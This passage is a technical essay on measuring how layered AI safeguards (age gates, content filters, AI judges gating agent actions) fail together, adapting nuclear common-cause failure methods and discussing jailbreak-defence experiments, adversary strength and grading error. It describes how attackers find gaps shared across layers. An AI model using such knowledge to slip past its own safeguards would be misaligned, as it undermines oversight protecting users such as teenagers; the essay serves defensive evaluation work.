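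A coupling factor can exist for years without causing trouble, so a clean incident record is weak evidence that none exists. How often components fail together also depends on the type of root cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares causes using records from US nuclear plants. Its starting estimates for the share of failures that hit several components at once were two to three times higher for environmental causes than for failures in general, and about half the general figure for defects and wear inside a component. Those ratios can't be assumed to hold for chatbots, but it seems plausible that a flaw inside one classifier would affect other layers less often than a problem in an input they all receive.

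### What to draw and what to leave to statistics

Under the rule in NUREG/CR-5485, analysts put the dependencies they know about into the diagram as explicit events. They use a statistical parameter, such as the beta or alpha factors of reliability engineering, only for the dependencies that remain.

Ma and colleagues apply the same division to digital control systems in nuclear plants. If two redundant copies of a program fail for the same reason, that is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. If one control system fails and disables several pieces of equipment, that is a dependency built into the design, though people often call it a common-cause failure too. Ma and colleagues want analysts to model such dependencies explicitly. An age gate that switches off three other layers is a dependency of this kind, while two filters built on the same model are more like the redundant copies.

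The approach also works for human error. The US power industry's research institute, EPRI (2026), splits each human failure into an independent part, a part due to known links such as a shared procedure, and a separate joint event for links nobody has identified.

The image app shows why the division is useful. Across all minors, the misses of the protective mode and the filter have a correlation of about 0.24. In this example the two layers are independent once the age gate's verdict is fixed, so the whole correlation comes from the gate. Someone who measured it without drawing the diagram might well attribute it to a shared model. If the operator halved the gate's miss rate to 5%, the correlation would drop to about 0.15 without any change to either layer. The earlier measurement would then be wrong, but the diagram could be corrected by updating only the gate's miss rate.

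An analyst who puts the age gate into the diagram and then also adds the 0.24 correlation counts the gate's effect twice, once as a branch and again in the correlation. Adding only the correlation that remains among minors on the same side of the gate avoids this.

### A checklist for AI products

To find the remaining dependencies, NUREG/CR-5485 has analysts screen components for things they share, such as a design, the staff who install and maintain them, a procedure or an environment. Components that share enough go into a group for closer study. An analyst can screen AI layers in the same way by checking every pair of layers in the stack against the following list.

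| Shared item | What to ask | How both layers could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Did developers build both layers on the same model? | Both misread the same request. |
| Training data | Did both learn from the same examples or labels? | Neither has seen this kind of request. |
| Policy text | Do both sets of rules come from one document? | An omission leaves the same gap in both. |
| Configuration service | Does one system turn both on and set their strictness? | One wrong setting weakens both. |
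| Age signal | Do both rely on the same estimate of the user's age? | A misclassified minor gets adult settings in both. |
| Vendor | Does one supplier build, host or update both? | The supplier's outage or bad update reaches both. |
| Release | Do changes to both go out together? | A faulty update weakens both on the same day. |

If two layers both depend on the configuration service or the age signal, that dependency usually adds another event to the diagram. A shared base model, training data or policy text is harder to draw, because nobody can list in advance every request that two related filters will both misread, so most of the effect has to be measured. A shared vendor or release mostly matters on particular days.

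Finding out which layers depend on which takes some digging, particularly with vendors. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. It also describes a 1998 event in which the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at one plant. The drives were different, but the pumps had similar parts. Similarly, two companies can sell moderation filters under different names that both started as the same open-weight model, and the buyer may have to ask to find this out.

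Layers that work differently can still depend on the same component downstream. At the Large Hadron Collider, Sakharov notes, separate systems monitor the magnets' power supply and the losses from the particle beam, but they may rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. In an AI product, a list of banned words and a language model acting as a judge might both send their verdicts to one service that does the blocking. If that service times out and lets the request through, both layers fail even though their verdicts were correct. Testing only the list and the judge would not reveal this, so at least some tests have to run all the way to what the user sees.

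Whether two layers depend on each other also varies with the harm. Sakharov judges independence for a given scenario and does not treat it as a fixed property of a barrier. For example, two filters that both use the age signal are tightly linked when the harm is a minor receiving adult material, but that link may not matter at all when the harm is an adult getting instructions for a weapon.

Neither AI analysts nor nuclear engineers have a formula for how many shared items are too many. The US standard for nuclear risk studies lists four coupling factors to consider (service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance), but the NRC found no guidance on how to weigh them, and its own modellers have relied largely on experience. To avoid underestimating the risk, some put the same diesel generators into several overlapping groups and counted the same joint failures more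 than once. The NRC now wants to remove those duplicates as far as possible. Where it is unclear whether two components belong together, it suggests calculating the result under different assumptions. An analyst unsure about two filters can do the same and, if the result hardly changes, leave the question open for now.

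## Deciding which joint failure to measure, and collecting the data

A dependency diagram shows where layers could fail together, but most of its branches still need numbers. Before collecting any, the analyst has to decide what counts as a joint failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse, and their tests of jailbreak defences show how much these quantities can differ.

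### Three ways of failing together

Suppose an image app has two filters, A and B, that should both block a fake picture of a classmate. Testers could try to get the picture past each filter separately, using whatever wording works against it. If they succeed with both, the filters are vulnerable on the same behaviour, meaning a particular harmful thing the product should not do. But the two successful requests may be very different, and perhaps no single request would get past both filters.

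Testers could instead write one request and give it to both filters. If neither blocks it, both have missed the same input. The rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) gives the probability of such a shared miss.

Testers could instead run the whole stack as users encounter it and record the output. The result can differ from what the layers' separate verdicts imply, because one layer may rewrite a request before the next receives it, and a determined tester can tailor the wording to the whole stack.

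An analyst cannot work out one of these rates from another. Suppose filters A and B are vulnerable on the same 80 behaviours out of 100. They might still never miss the same input, if B blocks every wording that gets past A. A tester facing both filters at once might then fail, or might find a new wording that gets past both. Results on a fixed list of requests don't show which would happen, since the new wording isn't on the list. If the whole stack lets through 5% of harmful requests, that figure doesn't show whether one strong filter or several mediocre ones stopped the rest.

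### A correlation of 0.62 with no safeguards at all

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from 2023. Two safeguards look for statistically odd text in the prompt, two are probes that read the model's internal activations, and one is a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers. Another adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the last runs several altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority. An automated adversary tried to obtain 100 harmful behaviours from the model behind each safeguard, and the researchers repeated everything three times with different random seeds.

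They also ran the adversary against the unprotected models. On Vicuna it obtained about 74% of the behaviours, largely the same ones each time, with an average correlation of 0.62 between two runs. Those runs involved no layers, so the behaviours, the adversary and the grading produced that correlation by themselves.

Excluding the guard model, the safeguards form fifteen pairs, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline from the unprotected model, and the three estimates of that baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair's correlation was distinguishable from the baseline. Someone who had not run the unprotected model would probably have reported a serious shared weakness. The layers were not independent, but much of the correlation arose because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others, and the experiment gives no reason to blame any particular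 pair.

A baseline also needs more than two runs. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the first two runs correlated at 0.50 and no pair of safeguards exceeded that, which looked like confirmation. Adding a third run lowered the average correlation to 0.30, with individual estimates from 0.17 to 0.50, so the comparison was no longer informative.

To measure misses on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. On Vicuna, the results of one text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither had blocked a single prompt, so every answer was the unprotected model's own. That correlation could be mistaken for complete coupling between the two safeguards. On Llama-2, a probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results still correlated at 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have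 failed anyway. Testers can easily avoid misreading either result by also running the same prompts with the safeguards off.

The guard model blocked so much that the researchers also tested the stack without it. On Vicuna, the remaining six layers together let harmful answers through on 57% of behaviours. When the layers were tested separately, all six failed on the same 47% of behaviours, while multiplying their separate failure rates gives 14%. The best single layer let harmful answers through on 65%. In all five Vicuna stacks with enough failures for a useful comparison, the assembled stack failed on more behaviours than its layers had all failed on in separate tests.

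Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions between layers, but chance in the attack may explain a good part of it. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on only about 67% of behaviours. Counting shared successes would therefore show an improvement of 7 percentage points even with no layers in place, and the gaps for actual pairs of layers were 7 to 9 points. Whatever the explanation, testing the layers separately made the stack look better than it was.

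### Which measure suits which user

An ordinary teenager usually accepts the answer to a request, so the relevant figure for these users is how often all the layers miss the same realistic request. If an age gate sets how strict the other layers are, testers should run each request at both the teen and adult settings.

A persistent user rewords a refused request or comes back the next day. Suppose 2% of single requests get past the stack. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 18% if the attempts are independent, but still 2% if the stack treats every version alike. The single-request rate is 2% in both cases, so testers have to give each participant ten attempts against the assembled stack and count the participants who succeed rather than the requests that get through.

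Measuring joint failure against skilled attackers also requires testing the assembled stack, with testers who adapt to it and have time and tools. Comparing which behaviours each layer is vulnerable on is a cheap way to find the harms that no current layer handles well, and so to decide where to run more expensive tests. This comparison doesn't represent any real user, though, because nobody faces the layers one at a time.

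### Running every layer on every case

Many stacks save money by stopping as soon as one layer blocks a request. If A comes first, the logs then contain B's verdicts only on requests that A let through. Those requests, once labelled, are enough to count joint misses, but not to calculate B's solo miss rate, the correlation between the layers, or how much B would catch if an update made A worse.

Logs are even less complete when a stack escalates only suspicious cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses little compute monitors every exchange with the chatbot Claude and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. During a month of testing on real traffic, from December 2025, the first classifier passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. The other 94.5% have no second verdict, so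 when the first classifier misses something, nobody can tell from the logs whether the second would have caught it.

The remedy is to run every layer on every test case, even cases another layer has blocked. The layers run in shadow mode, which means their verdicts are recorded but don't affect the user. Shadow mode alone doesn't guarantee paired verdicts. The Anthropic trial was a shadow deployment, but its more compute-intensive classifier received only the escalated exchanges. If running every layer on all live traffic costs too much, the operator can send the later layers a random sample of what the earlier ones cleared.

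Yang ran all five layers on all 1,119 test actions, including the harmless ones, and released the table of verdicts. In a similar table for a product, each row should record the case, the layer, the exact input the layer received, its verdict, and its numerical score if it gives one. The row also needs the account's age setting and the version of every model and rule set. With the scores, an analyst can recalculate miss rates for a stricter or looser threshold without repeating the test.

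Logs need to record the model version that actually responded, as well as the one requested. In Yang's tests, a different model from the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge, and for 36 of those 50, the only evidence was a log field naming the model that responded. The substitution affected 79% of the harmful cases in one test set and 32% in another. Without the log field, a difference between model versions could easily have been mistaken for a difference between kinds of request.

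The analyst should also decide in advance how to count a verdict that neither allows nor blocks an action. Yang's layers could send an action to a human for review. One judge's miss rate was 1.4% if a review counted as a catch and 9.8% if it counted as a miss, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A review is a catch only if somebody acts on it in time. Likewise, a parental alert that arrives three hours after a crisis shouldn't count as having stopped anything during those three hours.

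The wording of a test case can also reveal the correct answer. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a telltale word. On one set of 87 harmful cases, showing the descriptions to another judge reduced its misses from five to none.

Testers still need to test the assembled stack, even if they have shadow verdicts. When one layer alters a request, they need to record what the next layer does with both the original and the altered version. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system. They found that the assembled stack also refused more harmless requests than one would expect from the separate tests.

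### What counts as one trial

Suppose testers open one account as a thirteen-year-old, the age gate classifies the user as an adult, and the testers send a thousand prompts. Those prompts may reveal a lot about the content filter at its adult setting, but they all follow from a single error by the gate, so they cannot show whether it misses 5% of thirteen-year-olds or 95%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics called the design effect. If each group contains m trials and the correlation between results within a group is r, then

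effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

The age gate gives every prompt from one account the same verdict, so r is 1 and a thousand prompts from that account count as one trial. For a content filter, r is usually lower, because some prompts from the account get through and others don't. The table uses an r of 0.1 for the filter and shows how many independent trials a thousand prompts count as under three ways of spreading them.

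| Accounts | Prompts per account | Effective trials of the filter | Effective trials of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 50 | 169 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With an r of 0.1, one account gives no more information than ten independent trials of the filter, however many prompts it sends. Spreading the same number of prompts across twenty accounts gives far more. The same problem arises when testers write twenty paraphrases of one request, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a way to widen the margin of error for such groups. That method can fail with small samples. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

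The right unit depends on the layer and the claim. For a filter that judges each request, the unit can be the request, with a correction for requests from the same account. For an age gate, it has to be the account. For parental alerts, it has to be at least the conversation. Fowler describes testers discussing self-harm for 15 minutes on one account and trying again for 30 minutes on another, which counts as two missed alerts, however many messages the testers sent. If alerts also depend on an account's history, as the Youth AI Safety Institute suspects, the account is the safer unit for them too.

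Estimating how often an update makes several layers worse at once requires records from many releases, because each release counts as one observation. The tests in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cover the periods before and after a single launch, so they can show a good deal about ChatGPT in those periods but almost nothing about how often launches have this effect.

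Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur cites the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The share of prompts with a harmful case is therefore 1.2%, but readers can't calculate from the published numbers the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would encounter.

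A joint miss rate requires the same unit for every layer. An analyst who has a gate's miss rate per account and a filter's miss rate per request can get a joint rate per account by following a sample of accounts from sign-up and recording, for each, whether at least one harmful request got past every layer during, say, a month. The analyst could also weight the accounts by how many harmful requests they make and report a rate per request, but the two rates may differ a lot if a few accounts make most of the requests.

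### Choosing cases that resemble real use

A test set made of the hardest requests will exaggerate the joint miss rate for ordinary users, while one full of blunt requests will probably understate it. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is partly because the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks, though Kaur notes that no large public collection of real attacks exists to check them against. Finding no failures on such a benchmark puts no limit on the rate of harm in ordinary use unless someone can argue that the two kinds of request are related.

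The operator can get a more realistic estimate by sorting real requests into types and weighting the test results by how common each type is. Suppose two filters jointly miss 6% of requests about self-harm and 1% of requests for sexual content. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a joint miss rate of 3.5%. If 10% of the harmful requests teenagers send are about self-harm and the rest are for sexual content, the realistic rate is 1.5%. The report should still include both type-specific rates, because the filters still miss 6% of teenagers' self-harm requests and the mix may change.

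Sampling live traffic finds few joint misses. If 1% of a million requests are harmful and the stack misses 1% of those, roughly 990,000 requests get through and only 100 of them are joint misses. A random sample of 1,000 of the requests that got through would have about a 10% chance of including one. Counting misses therefore requires written test cases. Live samples are useful for deciding which kinds of request to write and how to weight them.

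Live samples should still include cases that every layer cleared. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that wrongly clearing a case always means missed harm, while wrongly blocking one always means a false alarm. A team that reviews only blocked requests and user complaints about them will therefore find false alarms but no joint misses. Traffic also changes as users and attackers adapt, so the team should record the date of the weights.

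### Errors in the grading

When there are thousands of answers to grade, another language model usually decides whether each one was harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked how consistent their grading model was by sending it 6,474 pairs of identical calls. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, the numerical score differed in 17.6% of the pairs and the harmful-or-not label in 4.7%. They responded by grading each distinct answer five times, taking the majority, and giving identical answers identical labels. Otherwise, two layers that returned the same text could have appeared to fail on different cases.

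The grader also refused to score 240 of 8,003 answers. A second model, from another developer, judged 167 of those 240 harmful. Counting those 240 answers as harmless would have lowered the adversary's measured success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. A test of teen protections could well have the same problem, because the answers a grader refuses to score may be the most explicit.

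One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had caught 69% of the answers the researcher considered harmful. The sample deliberately favoured difficult cases, so the figure for all answers is probably higher, and one person's labels can also be wrong. Using the human labels changed the baseline only from 0.62 to 0.59, and still no pair of safeguards stood out.

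When testers know how often a grader errs, they can correct the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula, which uses the grader's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it labels harmful) and specificity (the share of harmless answers it labels harmless):

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The grader's sensitivity and specificity are both estimated from a sample that people have labelled. Suppose the grader calls 10% of answers harmful and its specificity is 98%. If its sensitivity is 90%, the corrected rate is 9.1%. If its sensitivity is estimated at 20%, the corrected rate is 44%, but if the true sensitivity is 15%, the rate should be 62%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability when a grader is weak.

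*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that monitored customer transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of problem present. In one batch, the judge reported no problems. No formula can correct a zero like that, so only human labels can show whether the batch was clean.

Mislabeled test cases distort a joint estimate especially badly because they affect every layer at once. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests labeled harmful are harmless, and two good filters correctly let all 20 through. Those 20 will count as joint misses. If the true joint miss rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 3%, and the filters will look much more correlated than they are. People should therefore check every case that all the layers let through, even if they can only sample the rest.

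### Opponents who look for the shared gap

A more basic objection to measuring correlation is that it doesn't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make failures coincide when they normally would not. A reader raised this in a comment on an article in the magazine Foom about Dung and Mai's analysis of shared failure modes. The reader allowed that the analysis might help with current systems, and the article's author accepted the criticism.

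The objection holds for any correlation measured on a fixed set of requests. Two filters might each miss 10% of requests and both miss only 1%, but an attacker who finds that 1% can use it every time. Yang likewise warns against treating near-independence on a fixed test set as protection against an attacker who targets the shared gap. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* adds that a capable enough attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case it is better to build one very strong layer.

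The measurement is still useful because most teenagers using a chatbot are not searching for the gap, and for them the rate on realistic requests is the right one. Less correlated layers also leave a smaller gap, which should take longer to find. To measure failures against people who do search, the analyst has to drop the fixed list, test all the layers together, and specify the opponent the result applies to.

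A layer's measured failure rate can depend heavily on the adversary used to test it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's first adversary got harmful answers past their guard model on 3% of attempts. A second, which worked differently and used about a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded on 19%. An operator who had run only the first test would have badly underestimated how often the strongest layer in the stack could fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend naming the adversary beside every such figure and treating diversity measured against a weak adversary as an upper bound on the layers' diversity.

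Human testers differ just as much. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made hundreds of thousands of attempts on an earlier two-stage version of its classifiers, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experts outside the programme found such methods using considerable effort and automated tools. The number of attempts is a poor measure of how thorough a test was. Kaur counts an expert's hundred probes as one trial if each builds on the last, and would count a second trial only if another person started afresh, sharing nothing with the first.

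A failed attack is evidence that the safeguards work only if it could have succeeded without them. The seven-layer stack on Llama-2 let nothing harmful through in 300 attempts, but the same adversary succeeded against the unprotected model only 15% of the time. Testers should also run each campaign with the layers switched off.

For a teen product, the stated opponent might be a fifteen-year-old with one evening, advice from friends and no special software. The description should include how many attempts and accounts the teenager gets, and whether the product reveals which layer blocked a request, since knowing this makes the next attempt easier. A joint miss rate measured for this opponent is useful, but it shouldn't be used to support claims about professional attackers.

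## Estimating the joint miss rate and its uncertainty

Once every layer has judged every case, finding the joint miss rate of two layers only requires counting the cases both missed. Deciding how far to trust that count is harder, because a good stack produces few joint misses and the methods that compensate for small counts all add assumptions.

### The two-by-two table

Three of the four AI judges that Yang tested as gates on agents' actions were models from Anthropic's Claude family. Two of them, Haiku and Opus, gave these verdicts on the 560 actions that the gates should have blocked:

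| | Opus missed | Opus caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku missed | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Haiku caught | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

The 29 joint misses are 4.7 times the 6.2 expected if the two models' misses were independent (59 × 59 ÷ 560). Opus missed 29 of the 59 actions that Haiku missed, a conditional miss rate of 49%, compared with its miss rate of 11% across all 560 actions.

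The ratio of the joint miss rate to the rate predicted under independence is easy to explain but awkward to compare between pairs of layers, because its maximum depends on their solo miss rates. The maximum is 10 for two layers that each miss 10% of cases and 100 for two that each miss 1%.

Correlation has a fixed scale. For columns of zeros and ones, statisticians usually write it as φ rather than ρ. If a is the number of joint misses, b and c are the numbers of cases that only one layer missed, and d is the number that both caught, then

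φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For Haiku and Opus this gives 0.43. To find the ceiling on φ when the solo miss rates differ, suppose the weaker layer also misses everything that the better layer misses. The joint miss rate then equals the better layer's rate, p₁, and the formula reduces to

highest possible φ = √(p₁(1 − p₂) ÷ (p₂(1 − p₁)))

The ceiling on φ matters for another of Yang's judges, recorded as GPT-5.5. If a request for human review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions, and Haiku missed 6 of them. The φ for this pair is 0.25, which is 72% of its ceiling of 0.35. Haiku and Opus have a higher φ, 0.43, but it is only 43% of their ceiling.

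### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang also translates the joint miss rate into a number of layers. If n independent layers each missed a share g of cases, all of them would miss the same case with probability gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the solo miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the result is −2.96 ÷ −2.25, or 1.32. The two judges together are therefore equivalent to about one and a third independent judges. Ecologists similarly express a community's diversity as a number of equally abundant species.

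Complete coupling gives a value of 1 only when the layers' solo miss rates are equal. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest solo rate, so the lowest possible value is ln(smallest solo rate) ÷ ln(g), which rises above 1 as the solo rates move apart.

| Pair | Solo miss rates | Joint misses | Predicted if independent | φ | Highest possible φ | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
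| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 29 | 6.2 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 1.4%, 10.5% | 6 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 7 | 7.9 | −0.02 | 0.87 | 2.06 | 1.06 |

The 1.32 for Haiku and Opus is 32% of the way from its floor to 2, while the 1.40 for GPT-5.5 and Haiku is only 13% of the way. Without the floors, GPT-5.5 and Haiku would look slightly more independent than Haiku and Opus. Ignoring the floor is more misleading when one layer is very weak. Yang also tried a list of 50 banned patterns that missed 86% of the actions. Paired with the judges, the list had floors of 1.83 to 1.88, so its values of 1.91 to 1.97 are weak evidence of independence.

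The number of equivalent independent layers doesn't measure protection. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful cases count as two layers, but together they let a quarter of those cases through. If both layers instead miss the same 1% of cases, they count as only one layer but let just 1% through.

### Pairs of judges and pairs with a rule layer

The rule layer, which has 174 fixed patterns, missed 75 of the 560 actions (13.4%). Opus also missed 7 of those 75, for a joint miss rate of 1.3% (7 of 560). That is about one shared miss fewer than expected if the two layers failed independently, so the pair is equivalent to slightly more than two independent layers.

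The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, with φ between 0.15 and 0.60. The rule layer and any one judge were worth 1.80 to 2.13 layers, with φ between −0.04 and 0.04. If requests for human review count as misses, the ranges are 1.22 to 1.44 layers for two judges and 1.86 to 2.09 for the rule layer and one judge.

All five layers missed the same two actions. Multiplying their individual miss rates, which assumes the layers fail independently, predicts about 4 joint misses per million actions. The observed rate was roughly a thousand times higher, so the five layers gave only as much protection as 2.25 independent layers would.

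Yang later reran the three Claude judges using fixed model versions. The Sonnet judge, this time an older version, missed 21 actions instead of 95. With reviews counted as misses, pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and pairs with the rule layer 1.88 to 2.18. In these tests, the difference between the two kinds of pair was more stable than the solo miss rates.

Only the method carries over to a teen mode, because these safeguards are gates on agents' actions rather than child-safety layers, and no opponent adapted to them.

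The contrast was also weaker on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky code from another team. Yang tested 558 of its command-line snippets, and every layer missed most of them. The rule layer missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. Such high miss rates raise the floors, so it is fairer to compare pairs by how far each got from its floor to 2, which represents full independence. Pairs of judges got 11% to 19% of the way, and pairs with the rule layer got 43% to 49%. On the original actions, scored the same way, pairs with the rule layer got 86% to 110% of the way. The rule layer still looked more independent than the judges on RedCode-Exec, but its pairs got only about halfway to full independence, so a rule layer and a judge are not always worth two layers.

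### Exact intervals for small counts

A different sample of actions could easily have produced four or eleven joint misses instead of seven. The usual margin of error, about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, works badly for such small counts. For the two actions that all five layers missed, it gives a range of −0.14% to 0.85%, which includes impossible negative rates.

An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this. Its upper end is the true miss rate that would produce a count at or below the observed one only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the true miss rate that would produce a count at or above it only 2.5% of the time. The table shows this interval for Yang's counts.

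| Layers | Joint misses | Joint miss rate | Exact 95% interval | Product of solo rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 5.2% | 3.5% to 7.4% | 1.1% |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 1.3% | 0.5% to 2.6% | 1.4% |
| All five layers | 2 | 0.36% | 0.04% to 1.3% | 0.0004% |

For all five layers, the upper end of the interval is about thirty times the lower end, but even the lower end is more than a hundred times the product of the layers' individual miss rates. Two joint misses are enough to rule out multiplication for this stack, though too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The interval for the rule layer and Opus contains the product of their miss rates, but also rates almost twice as high.

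An interval for the number of equivalent layers should also allow for error in the solo miss rates. The bootstrap can do this by randomly drawing 560 cases from the original 560, with repeats allowed, recalculating the number of equivalent layers, and repeating the process thousands of times. With reviews counted as misses, Yang's bootstrap interval for Haiku and Opus is 1.24 to 1.41, compared with 1.17 to 1.48 when only the joint miss rate varies. The bootstrap interval is narrower because samples with more joint misses also tend to have higher solo miss rates, and the two effects partly cancel.

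The bootstrap is unreliable when joint misses are very rare. For stacks with two joint misses, 13.7% of Yang's resamples contained none, which leaves the number of equivalent layers undefined. If the original data contain no joint misses, neither can any resample, and the method wrongly suggests that the joint miss rate is exactly zero.

Exact intervals also assume that the cases are independent. For tests that include twenty versions of each request, Kaur recommends publishing the exact interval for the actual counts alongside one from a model that lets the miss rate vary between groups of versions, such as a beta-binomial model. Putting the reduced, "effective" number of cases into the exact formula is a poor substitute because the formula requires a whole number, and the effective number usually isn't one.

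### When testers find no joint misses

Yang's 560 actions came from three collections. In one, with 129 actions, the rule layer never missed an action that any of the judges also missed. This is a good result, but the true joint miss rate could still be well above zero.

If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

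upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for side effects in small medical trials. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, the limit is close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 people that report no harm. For the 129 actions, the limit is 2.3%.

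If there are no joint misses in 1,000 test cases, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Two filters that each miss 1% of requests would both miss 0.01% if they failed independently, which is a thirtieth of that upper limit. Kaur calculated that ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 cases with no joint misses, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956.

Testers also need the stack's true joint miss rate to be well below the rate they want to rule out. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 cases has only a 5% chance of containing no joint misses. That chance rises to 74% if the true rate is 1 in 100,000. A single joint miss raises the number of cases required from about 30,000 to about 47,000.

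A published result of "0%" can be weaker evidence than a count of zero, because it may have been rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that the exact count cannot be established from a reported 0% unless the developer also gives the number of cases and the rounding rule. Four joint misses in 1,000 cases would round to 0%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%, three times the upper limit for zero joint misses in 1,000.

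Testing the layers separately and combining their upper limits appears to require far fewer tests than testing them together. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study a related shortcut in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, for dangerous tasks that an AI agent can complete only by passing several steps in order. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests of each of four steps. At 97.5% confidence, those forty failures limit its chance of passing all four steps in a single run to about 1 in 17,000. If the agent instead failed forty tests of the whole task, the limit would be 8.8%.

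The saving requires that, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next step is no higher than it was in the separate tests, and the tests themselves don't check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which one hidden factor makes all attempts succeed or all fail. If the factor is favourable with probability r, the agent passes two steps with probability r rather than r². A request written in a language that neither of two filters can process would have the same effect. Clean tests of separate layers therefore cannot establish a low joint miss rate without evidence about what the layers share.

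### Testing more of the hard cases

Testers can find more joint misses with the same effort by concentrating on hard cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers programs proved correct outside one risky region of inputs. If a share w of all inputs falls in that region and the program fails on a share p of those, the overall failure rate is w × p, so testers only need to sample the region. If w is 5%, ruling out an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 means ruling out a rate of 1 in 500 inside the region, which takes about 1,500 cases without a failure instead of 30,000.

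Nobody can prove that an AI filter is perfect on easy requests, so testers have to sample those too. Suppose 5% of harmful requests in real use are hard and 95% are easy. Testers try 1,500 hard requests and find 30 joint misses, a rate of 2%. They try 500 easy ones and find none. Weighting each rate by its group's share of harmful requests gives an estimated overall joint miss rate of 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.1%.

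Most of the uncertainty in the 0.10% estimate comes from the easy requests, which the testers sampled least, so testing another thousand hard requests would hardly reduce it. None of the 500 easy requests tested was a joint miss, but by the rule of three, the joint miss rate on easy requests could still be as high as 0.6%, which would add 0.57 percentage points to the total. A single joint miss among the 500 would have raised the estimate to 0.29%.

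The estimate also depends on how the testers define "hard". If they define it as a borderline score from one of the filters, harmful requests that this filter scored as clearly safe are counted as easy, and these may include some of the most serious joint misses. It is safer to sort requests by topic, language or length before any layer has processed them. The weights also need checking, because the estimate in the example doubles if hard requests make up 10% of harmful use rather than 5%.

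*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) offers a partial solution for conventional software when its pattern of use changes. It adjusts a limit on the program's failure rate according to how often each segment of code runs under the new pattern. There is no obvious equivalent for a neural network, because nearly every request passes through the same calculations. Analysts can reweight the results by type of request, but they have to assume that the miss rate within each type has stayed the same.

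### Why "no correlation detected" does not mean "independent"

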